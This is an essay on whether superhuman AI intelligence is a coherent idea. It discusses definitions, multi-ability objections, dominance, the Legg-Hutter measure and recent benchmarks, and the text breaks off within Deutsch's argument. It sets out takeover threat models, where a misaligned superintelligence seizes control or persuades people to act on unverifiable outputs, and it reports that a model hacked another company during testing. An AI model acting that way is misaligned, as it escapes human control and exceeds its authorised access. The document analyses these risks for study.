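# Is superhuman intelligence a coherent idea, and do critics of AI risk deny it without noticing?

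## What does it mean to call an intelligence superhuman?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far exceeds human beings in almost everything people use their minds for. Writers on the subject usually mean a machine, such as the one the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Much of the literature follows a later definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People who argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic usually start from the premise that an AI could be much more intelligent than any human. Some critics openly reject this premise as meaningless or impossible. Others don't dispute it and attack the rest of the argument. Defenders of the argument accuse some of these other critics of tacit denial, which means accepting the premise in words but raising objections that work only if the AI lacks an ability it would have under the premise.

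An April 2025 interview shows how hard it can be to tell whether people agree that superhuman intelligence is a coherent idea. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was talking to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked on forecasts at the research group Epoch AI and then founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Programs that play the board game Go have far surpassed the best human players in Elo rating, a score based on a player's results against other players. Patel asked whether superhuman intelligence is a coherent concept in that sense, and whether AI systems would reach it across the broad range of human abilities.

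Besiroglu said that he expected such capabilities but did not find the concept "particularly meaningful or helpful". AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others, he said, so calling one human-level "on average" requires choosing an average, and it is unclear which to choose. The idea of a machine that beats humans at every task avoids this problem, and he said of it, "I guess it's coherent". He still preferred to think about effects, because the economy could accelerate drastically without such a machine, and the machine might change nothing if it were very slow or very expensive. Erdil made a similar point about Go. A Go program can meaningfully be called superhuman, but its developers see a curve that keeps rising, and the human level is not a special point on it.

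The New Savanna blog post *The concept of superintelligence just isn't that useful* (2025) reprints the exchange with the comment that superintelligence is "a useless concept if ever there was one". Besiroglu's own position is milder and easier to defend. He was forecasting economic growth, and the threshold may well be unhelpful for that purpose. It could still be the right thing to ask about for someone worried about whether people can keep control of the machines they build.

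### Definitions

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This standard is strict, because a machine that outdid every scientist and statesman but wrote poor jokes would fail it, if writing jokes is an intellectual activity.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far ahead of even the most gifted people in nearly all fields, among which he named "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". He left open what it is made of and whether it is conscious. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he changed the definition to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every domain that matters. Both definitions allow a few gaps in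 ability but require a large lead. Besiroglu's definition is stricter about breadth because it requires a machine to be better than humans on every task. However, the machine would need to be only slightly better.

Bostrom wrote in 1998 that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They do things no individual can, but he did not count them as intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For instance, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

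In the 2014 book he distinguished three forms that a superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, sets them out:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. An AI with Einstein's abilities that ran two hundred times as fast as he did would get through five years of his work in about nine days.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A million well-coordinated copies of the mathematician John von Neumann might be one.
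- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, as humans can follow arguments that no chimpanzee can.

The summary compares these forms to a baker who bakes a cake faster, bakes more cakes, or bakes better ones. The forms suit different work. Someone who thinks ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching will find it only a little sooner than one would alone. A collective does best on tasks that split into parts, and it loses time to communication among its members. For example, when a thief takes chewing gum from a store owned by Target, the American retail chain, the company reacts at the speed of the employee standing there. Any greater intelligence the company has went into its procedures months or years earlier.

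Existing organisations also fall well short of the collective form. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *collective superintelligence* defines it as a system that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom also thought that each of the three forms could eventually build the others, so although their direct abilities differ, they may ultimately be able to achieve the same things.

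### How the word has spread

Later definitions differ most in whom they compare AI with. A petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, describes AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each human individually or all of them together. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes the petition alongside comments by the physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark, who gave as a clear case an AI, or a cluster of AIs, "smarter than all of humanity together". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had already used that benchmark, writing of systems whose capabilities would far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole.

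A machine can be smarter than any one person and still lose to eight billion people with their laboratories, armies and libraries. A proposal of January 2026 therefore gives the two benchmarks separate names. A "moderate superintelligence" is smarter than any human, and an "overwhelming superintelligence" is so much smarter than humanity put together that it could outplan everyone at once. The proposal rests on the view that people could build the moderate kind and survive, whereas the overwhelming kind would probably kill everyone unless its makers had given it almost exactly the right goals. Opponents replied that "superintelligence" had always suggested the stronger meaning, much as Superman is in a different class from the strongest man alive. A stronger objection is that whether a machine overwhelms humanity also depends on humanity's defences, so "overwhelming" describes the machine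 in relation to its surroundings and is not strictly a degree of intelligence.

The word acquired a far weaker official use on September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". For the order's purposes, the new term covers exactly the technologies that federal law already classes as artificial intelligence. According to Mondaq's legal analysis, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that means any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set. A program that recommends films would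 count. Trump explained that the technology is "not artificial. It's very powerful", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. He gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress that reflects what the newest systems can do.

Part of the industry followed about a month later, when Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX spoke of "super intelligence" on earnings calls. The heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept to "AI". In Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, the journalist Amanda Caswell objected that the older meaning depends on breadth. A calculator beats her at arithmetic, she wrote, without being more intelligent than a person in any meaningful sense. Her objection is sound, but a change of label in Washington is not evidence that Bostrom's kind of superintelligence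 exists, or that it is a marketing invention.

### Three claims inside the premise

Someone who says that an AI could be much more intelligent than any human may be committed to up to three claims. The comparison claim is that it makes sense to call one mind more intelligent than another, even when they are different kinds of mind. The gap claim is that a mind could exceed the best humans by a large margin in the domains that matter. The assessment claim is that the margin could be so large that humans could not tell whether that mind's judgements are good.

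Someone can accept the comparison claim alone. Most people will say that a human is more intelligent than a chimpanzee, but they may still think that the best human minds are already close to the upper limit, for example because the outcomes people care about depend so much on chance that no intellect could predict them much better. Other critics reject even the comparison claim because they hold that intelligence consists of many abilities with no common scale. Besiroglu's remark about jagged profiles is a mild form of that objection.

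The gap claim does not imply the assessment claim. Suppose a machine finds the two prime factors of a 300-digit number, which no unaided person could do in a lifetime. Anyone with enough patience can check the answer by multiplying the factors. If all superhuman work were like that, machines could be far better than people at finding answers, and people could still judge every answer.

Patel's interview comes close to the assessment claim. He asked whether people will be able to understand the considerations that future AIs act on, given that no chimpanzee can understand an argument the way a human might. Besiroglu replied that people will fail to understand many things, and that this is already true. He thought it "overkill" to want every individual to have access to all the considerations behind an outcome. He would much rather live with advanced products and inventions he doesn't understand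 than without them.

This concedes a good deal, but it differs from the assessment claim in two ways. First, it is about failing to understand how something works, while the assessment claim is about being unable to tell whether it works. A passenger who knows no aerodynamics can still find out how often aeroplanes crash. Second, what one person doesn't understand today, someone else usually does, whereas the assessment claim is about humans in general, including experts. Besiroglu's trade looks attractive as long as somebody can tell good inventions from bad ones. His answer does not deal with the case where nobody can, and the people making the trade have no way of knowing what they got.

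The assessment claim is most plausible for quality superintelligence, one of Bostrom's three forms. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, define it as a system at least as fast as the typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". A human could have taken each step in the reasoning of a speed superintelligence, another of the three forms, so people with enough time could in principle retrace it, although in practice the machine would run far ahead of them. We can't infer the same about the reasoning of a quality superintelligence.

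### Coherent, possible, near and dangerous

Disputes about superintelligence often fail to separate the questions of whether it is coherent, possible, near or dangerous. A concept is coherent if we can state it without contradiction or meaningless words. "The largest whole number" fails this test. The idea of a perpetual-motion machine is coherent because everyone understands what it would be, even though the laws of physics rule it out.

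The case that superintelligence is possible rests mostly on comparisons between brains and computers. According to Bostrom's figures in *Superintelligence 5*, electronic components run about ten million times as fast as neurons and communicate about two million times as fast. A computer can also be larger than a brain, which has to fit inside a skull. Programmers can copy and edit software, which nobody can do with a brain. Bostrom's figures make a strong case that machines could think faster than people, but a weaker one that they could think better, because speed does not obviously improve the quality of thought.

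When superhuman AI will arrive is a separate question, and forecasts of it have a poor record. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and the website Boys Who Cried AI lists this among the failed predictions about AI. He was wrong about the timing, but that doesn't make his definition any less clear. Bostrom's 1998 forecast of superhuman AI within the first third of this century still has some years to run. In the interview with Patel, Erdil expected AI that can do literally everything a remote worker does to arrive in around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years earlier. Both therefore treated superhuman capability as coherent, possible and fairly distant.

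Progress since then has been fast. In April 2025, Erdil supported his view by remarking that AI systems could not even book a flight properly. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. CBS News reported in September that an OpenAI model had hacked another company, Hugging Face, during testing. Experts still disagreed that month about how much of this amounts to general ability. Tegmark thought humans were close to being outsmarted, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected superintelligence within one to ten years. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that current systems were "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". Darrell West of the Brookings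 Institution expected a comprehensive match with human skills to take years, if not decades, and said people were still better at multitasking. Multitasking is a doubtful example now that AI agents work in teams. The more serious disagreement is over breadth, because Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all domains and the evidence is much better for some domains than for others.

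Calling an intelligence superhuman does not imply that it is dangerous. Good opened his paper by saying that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, so he thought not building one was the greater risk. An AI with ordinary abilities might still do enormous harm if it had many copies and good access to other people's computers, and some people who worry about AI takeover think a takeover would not require superintelligence.

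### Where the premise enters the argument for risk

The best-known argument for catastrophic risk nevertheless relies on the premise at more than one point. Its first step comes from Good, who argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom's 2014 book is largely about what happens if that condition fails. The machine's goals may differ from those of its makers, and if it is also much more capable than they are, it could take control from them.

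*Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular introduction from 2016, illustrates the gap claim with lions. Lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, yet people keep them in zoos, and intelligence is the only advantage people have. The FAQ also considers locking the machine in a sealed cave with no internet connection as a precaution. The machine is then useless unless somebody acts on what it produces. If it offers a chemical as a cure for cancer, people must decide whether to manufacture it and inject it into millions of patients. The assessment claim matters to that decision, because the cave may be a reasonable precaution if chemists and doctors can establish what the chemical does, but it protects nobody if they can only trust the machine.

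The argument also depends on claims about the machine's goals and how quickly its abilities grow, and a critic can dispute either while accepting everything in the premise. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, which breaks Bostrom's case into separate premises in order to attack them, objects mainly to how little Bostrom says in his book about what intelligence is, rather than to his claims about goals or growth.

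## Can one mind be smarter than another if intelligence is many abilities?

Some critics reject even the least demanding part of the premise, that one mind can be smarter than another. They argue that if intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, nothing determines which of two different collections is greater.

### The case against a single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave a well-known version of this objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 post on his blog, The Technium. He called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension. He was attacking charts like one in Bostrom's book, which run from a small animal to a genius as though intelligence were loudness, and so make it easy to imagine a level above the genius. Kelly wrote that nobody has a scientific way to rank animals as different as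 a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Zoologists measure many kinds of animal thinking, and an animal that does badly on one measure may do superbly on another. A squirrel, by his account, can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person.

He compared the chart to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Every species alive today is the product of the same three billion years of successful reproduction, so in that sense a cockroach is as evolved as a person. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because species that have evolved for the same length of time can still differ in a particular ability, as cheetahs and tortoises do in speed.

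Kelly also predicted that AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions, "but no one entity will do all we do better". He argued that design involves trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many jobs passably but none very well, and he expects the same of minds. He also pointed to two centuries of industrial machinery. Machines as a group outrun people, lift more and cut more precisely, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

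The forecast that no machine will ever do everything better than people fits badly with the charge of meaninglessness, because it assumes that "better at everything" means something. The trade-off argument also applies only to designs of similar size and cost. A superintelligence would have to beat people, not the best specialised machine at each task, and it could use far more hardware than fits inside a skull. The history of machinery is better evidence for Kelly, although few engineers ever had a reason to build one machine that does everything a body does.

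The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor renewed the objection in their 2025 essay on AI as a normal technology, writing that intelligence is not well defined, "especially as a comparison between different species", let alone measurable on a single scale. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes and replies to this passage. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to ask about power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, which people have increased by using tools. Power is closer to what worries people about AI, but it also has many parts. A government may be able to destroy a foreign city but unable to lower inflation at home. If having many parts made comparisons of intelligence meaningless, it would make comparisons of power meaningless too.

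The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the most careful version of the case in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They consider a system generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings. Suppose someone lists every type of task, weights each one, tests a system on all of them and combines the results into a score of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there will always be another method that is about as plausible and gives a very different score, so any precise figure is arbitrary.

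They also don't think human performance is a neutral benchmark. Most human plans would fail at once in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and people can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. IQ tests don't solve the problem either. In people, a good score may indicate a wider set of abilities, but a language model can score above the human average without having those abilities.

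Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore call AI a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman with subhuman performance, sometimes within a single domain. They think people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines have a different architecture from brains. They consider a machine that beats people at virtually all intellectual tasks much less likely than one with great strengths and lasting weaknesses.

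They nevertheless compare different kinds of mind in one case, writing that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This comparison doesn't depend on choosing the right metric, because nearly all plausible metrics give the same result.

### When every weighting agrees

A small example shows when that kind of agreement is possible. A human and two machines take three tests, each marked out of ten. The last two columns give their average scores, first with the tests weighted equally and then with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

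| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Equal weights | Weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Machine B | 9 | 4 | 8 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| Machine C | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8.7 | 8.9 |

Machine B beats the human by three points on two of the tests and loses by three on the second test. B therefore comes out ahead if the tests are weighted equally, but the human comes out ahead if the second test carries more than half of the total weight. The scores don't determine how much weight the second test should get, so Kelly's objection is right about the human and B.

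Machine C leads the human by three points, two points and three points, so its weighted average will be between two and three points higher whatever positive weights we choose. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one, so C dominates the human. Dominance depends only on the order in which the candidates finish on each test, so C still dominates even if a nine in chess isn't comparable to a nine in diplomacy.

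Having many abilities therefore prevents a ranking only when neither mind dominates the other. Kelly's animals have no ranking because each presumably beats the others at something. Model X and Model Y may rank the human and machine B differently, but they can't rank machine C differently as long as both count the same three tests and give better results higher scores. The argument from many abilities shows that a great many pairs of minds have no ranking. To reject the comparison claim, a critic needs to show that no pair has one, and the argument doesn't establish that.

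Complete dominance is rare, though. Humans don't dominate squirrels if finding acorns is one of the tests. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in "virtually all" domains, so a machine could satisfy it and still be worse than people at a few things.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, they say that if one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, there is no obvious way to judge which is smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other is better at two thousand things, they say it seems silly to insist that the two are equally smart.

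Suppose a machine leads a person by the same margin on two thousand tasks and trails by that margin on one. The person comes out ahead overall only if that one task counts for more than all the others together. If the person's lead on it is ten times the machine's usual lead, the task needs only a little over an eleventh of the total weight, but that is still about two hundred times the average weight of the others. So a mind that leads on nearly every task ranks higher under every weighting except some very lopsided ones.

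The argument shouldn't rest on the number two thousand alone, however. Anyone can turn one skill into many by listing two thousand musical genres, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is a definitive way to divide up tasks. What the exceptions are matters more. Squirrels are better than a logging company at finding acorns, but that doesn't help them against the company. A machine that could do everything except handle physical objects would need robots or willing people to achieve many of its goals, and that one weakness might decide a conflict. So near-dominance supports predictions about a contest if the exceptions wouldn't decide it, which someone has to check in each case.

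Yudkowsky and Soares say it is enough that AIs will eventually surpass people "on skills of immense practical importance", so in the end they don't rely on an overall ranking. This claim is easier to defend than one about general intelligence, and it supports their argument about danger if the skills are the right ones.

*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from the same supplement, also rejects the demand for a definition. It notes that in the last thirty years seventy-seven humans and no chimpanzees have won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and it uses "intelligence" as a label for whatever it is about human brains that explains this. It adds that people used fire before they understood combustion, and that a forest fire burns people who know no chemistry. The comparison with fire is a good reply to the view that an undefined thing can't be real or dangerous, but it is weaker evidence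 that intelligence is one thing. The human advantage over chimpanzees may come from several sources, such as language, skilful hands and the habit of learning from earlier generations, and a machine could have some of them without the others.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

A more ambitious reply to the critics is to supply the missing scale, as the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter attempted to do in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from a definition much like Chilson and Schwitzgebel's, on which an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments, and expressed it mathematically.

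In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between zero and one, and the agent responds with an action. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think that nearly any game, test or problem fits this pattern. Their measure is

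Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the probability of each possible action.
- μ is an environment, which is a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds one.
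- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.
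- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

Legg and Hutter explain in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that environments can't all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them and no limit to their complexity. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that follow Occam's razor by preferring simple explanations. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) reports that the formula ranks simple adaptive agents sensibly, but calls it a theoretical definition unsuitable for testing real agents directly. According to *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can work out the complexity of every environment.

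Another problem with the measure is that a task's complexity depends on the programming language used to describe it, or in the theory's terms, on the reference machine that runs the program. A task that takes three bits to describe on one machine may take five on another. Without this problem, the measure would still be an answer to Kelly, because there would be a fact about which of two minds is more intelligent, even though people would have to estimate it.

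The choice of reference machine can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent X expects a reward of 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent Y expects 0.6 and 1.0. On a reference machine where the first environment takes three bits and the second takes five, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32. X scores about 0.119 and Y about 0.106, so X ranks as more intelligent. On another machine the lengths are swapped, and Y ranks higher, with about 0.144 to X's 0.053.

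In many uses of complexity, the choice of machine does limited harm, because a theorem guarantees that switching machines changes program lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits. When predicting a sequence of symbols, switching adds only a fixed number of errors. The guarantee helps much less with the intelligence measure, because twenty extra bits reduce a weight by a factor of about a million.

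Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how heavily an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They take any policy that a computer can follow, however foolish, and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the policy. The first time the agent departs from it, the rewards drop permanently to zero. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment an enormous weight. On that machine, an agent hardly ever gains by departing from the foolish policy, which scores almost as highly as any policy can. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter designed, gets the top score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure, but it can score close to the minimum when the two machines differ. Leike and Hutter concluded that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective".

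Defenders can reply that these machines are contrived and look for a natural one. Legg and Hutter suggested choosing the universal machine with the fewest internal states, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeated the idea. This rule would settle the choice, but it is hard to see why having few states should make a machine better for measuring intelligence. *Artificiality's First Exam*, a test from October 2026, instead measures the complexity of puzzles with a language model, Qwen3-14B. Text takes more bits to encode when the model gives it a lower probability. One puzzle includes the string "hcr3", which is March spelled backwards, cut to three letters and numbered. The puzzle's first five terms take 100.6 bits. A model trained on different text would presumably produce a different figure.

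Another objection would stand even if everyone agreed on a machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of ordinary text. Yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones, so an agent could do badly in nearly every environment and lose very little of its score.

Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across the whole set of computable environments. Whenever two agents act differently at some point, some environment rewards only the first agent's action and another rewards only the second's, so each agent wins somewhere. This is true even of an agent that repeats the same action for ever. Anyone who requires superiority in every conceivable environment must therefore deny that a person is more intelligent than such an agent.

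A sensible comparison needs a limited set of tasks, and Bostrom supplies one with his phrase "domains of interest". Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object that the interest is human. They would be right, and this would be a serious fault in a ranking of all possible minds. But when we ask whether machines could take control away from people, the question itself makes tasks such as engineering, strategy and negotiation relevant.

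### Could a machine be larger than a human?

On April 1, 2017, nine researchers, including Max Tegmark, published *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage et al., 2017), a parody of the arguments against superintelligence. They give seven mock proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human being. They don't name their targets, but most are easy to recognise.

| Argument about size | Argument about intelligence |
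|---|---|
| Nobody fully understands how a single cell grows into an adult, so nobody can build anything larger. | Nobody understands how the brain produces intelligence, so nobody can build anything smarter. |
| "Human-level largeness" might refer to height, weight, volume or something else, so it means nothing. | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. |
| People can stand on chairs or on each other's shoulders, so they can be as large as they like. | Human minds can understand anything, given enough time and memory. |
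| Our ancestors had reason to fear larger rivals, so the belief in large machines is a product of evolution and therefore false. | Fear of superintelligence comes from human instincts about dominance, so we can dismiss it. |
| A machine and a human together are always larger than the machine alone. | People working with AI will always outperform AI. |
| No machine could be "larger than life". | Machines lack consciousness or real understanding, so they can't be truly intelligent. |
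| Quantum mechanics and Gödel's incompleteness theorem rule it out. | The same theories show that minds can do what no machine can. |

Some of these parodies are fair. Where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true, and a machine without an inner life could still plan better than people. The parody about humans and machines together understates the weakness of the argument it mocks. A person and a machine together are always larger than the machine alone, but they aren't always smarter, because adding a weak player to a strong team can make the team worse.

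The second argument in the table is Kelly's, and it was circulating in the same year as his essay. The AI Futures Project uses the parody to answer Narayanan and Kapoor's version of it. There is no good answer to whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, or whether a hot-air balloon has a negative size if weight is the measure, but everyone can still say with confidence that a jumbo jet is larger than a human. The AI Futures Project argues similarly that it may be meaningless to ask whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew, and nobody who ignored this could make good predictions about Mozart or the shrew.

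The snake corresponds to machine B and the jumbo jet to machine C. The jet is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it is bigger however we combine those measurements. This dominance is why the parody refutes the step from "there are many measures" to "no machine can exceed us".

The comparison with size is less successful in another respect. Size has agreed units, so anyone with a tape measure and a large enough scale can compare a jet with a person. Kelly used the same aircraft to make the opposite point. He asked whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747, and observed that nobody has a measure that would tell us. Intelligence is more like complexity than length, because it also lacks agreed units.

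The claim that one mind dominates another is easier to support for tasks with checkable results than for some of the abilities people most want in their leaders. Dominance only requires ranking the two minds on each task, so a task with a clear winner needs no unit of intelligence. In Go one player wins, and a proof either passes a computer's check or doesn't. But people with the same evidence disagree for decades about whose political judgement was right. Bostrom's 1998 definition included general wisdom and social skills, and if nobody can agree on who did better at those, nobody can establish dominance over a set of tasks that includes them.

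The parody also has no counterpart to Kelly's argument about trade-offs. Nobody thinks that making a machine longer will stop it from being heavy, but a mind built to excel at some things might be poor at others. Garfinkel and colleagues mention in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human beings in one narrow dimension. Their paper gives no reason to expect future AI to resemble a jumbo jet more than a lamp post, and only evidence about actual machines could provide one. Comparing a tree shrew with Mozart doesn't help, because both had mammalian brains, and the differences between them may be a poor guide to a machine with an unfamiliar mixture of strengths.

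### How uneven current systems are

Four days after the announcement of an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, researchers at Google released a test of things that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions in 20 categories, such as counting objects, doing simple arithmetic and following instructions. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. Another is to list the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

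Oran Kelly (not the essayist Kevin Kelly) led the work, and began with widely shared social media posts about silly mistakes by AI models. His team then wrote new questions, each testing a single ability. They kept a question only if at least one of five models then available got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be simple to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge, and embarrassing for an advanced model to fail. Each question in the exam belongs to a family of four close variants. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the exam has 544 questions, of which 316 include images and 228 are text only, and that the team keeps 432 private so that developers can't train models on them.

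The team tested 18 models. On a single try, the best five answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. Given several tries, all five solved every family at least once. The strictest measure counts a family only if the model gets all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

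Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas, these included misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have answered every question correctly in only about 70% of question families. It did so in 92.4%, so its mistakes cluster in a small number of families, as one would expect from a system with specific weaknesses.

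The researchers selected these questions because models had failed them, so a random sample of easy questions would presumably have produced fewer failures. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, even though the team kept only questions that at least three out of four raters answered correctly. The best models therefore beat people on one try, on a test chosen to be easy for people and hard for models. A person with the raters' accuracy whose mistakes fell at random would get 16 answers in a row right only about a fifth of the time. Human mistakes probably cluster too, which would make the true figure higher, but it isn't obvious that people would be more consistent than the models.

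Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against reading too much into this kind of failure. People fall for optical illusions that might look ridiculous to a mind that doesn't, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence. Repeated errors of the same type are better evidence than a single absurd one, and the exam does show that vision is still a weakness.

Two of the tested models are a real example of Model X and Model Y. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 swept 73.7% of the families, outside the top five and well below Astra. Yet at its highest setting, Fable leads Astra on the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Neither model dominates the other, so which is smarter depends on what one counts.

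The evidence against dominance over people is much stronger for tasks that involve hands. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a November 2026 test in which Artificial Analysis had nine leading models control a simulated humanoid robot. All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None of them got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes. The models had trouble grasping things, and when they managed to move a box onto a shelf, they squeezed it between the robot's palms.

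The equipment may account for some of that gap. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from five attempts out of ten to all ten, with no change to the model. One could also dispute whether grasping belongs in the comparison, since Bostrom's definition concerns cognitive performance. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that grasping with five fingers requires intelligence, and decades of difficulty in building robots that can do it suggest that they are right.

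Mowshowitz sees a different gap. He considers Astra very high in intelligence and very low in wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems and then struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one person's judgement of one model, and he notes that some users like Astra. Wisdom is an ability that Bostrom listed by name in 1998. With a lapse of wisdom, unlike a missed dish or a miscounted mug, reasonable people can disagree about whether it happened.

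## Could humans with enough time and tools match any mind?

Someone can accept that machines will outscore people on nearly every test and still deny that any mind could surpass ours in kind. On this view, other minds may think faster, remember more or have better equipment, but they can't have a thought that people are incapable of having. If so, quality superintelligence is impossible, and people could eventually understand anything a machine worked out.

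### Deutsch's argument from universal computers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computation, is a prominent defender of universality, the thesis that human minds can understand anything that any mind can, given enough time and memory. He draws on the fact that a general-purpose computer can imitate any other computer by copying it one elementary step at a time. A pocket calculator can't play chess however long it runs, but an old laptop could do everything a supercomputer does, given far more time and perhaps much more storage.

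Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, applies this to minds in a few sentences. He gives more of the reasoning in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012) and in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. A program on a general-purpose computer could imitate anything that the laws of physics require an object to do, given enough time and memory. Brains are physical objects, so thinking is a form of computation.
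2. The human brain is itself a general-purpose computer, able to run any program.
3. The only limits that a brain's hardware places on thought are therefore its speed and its memory.
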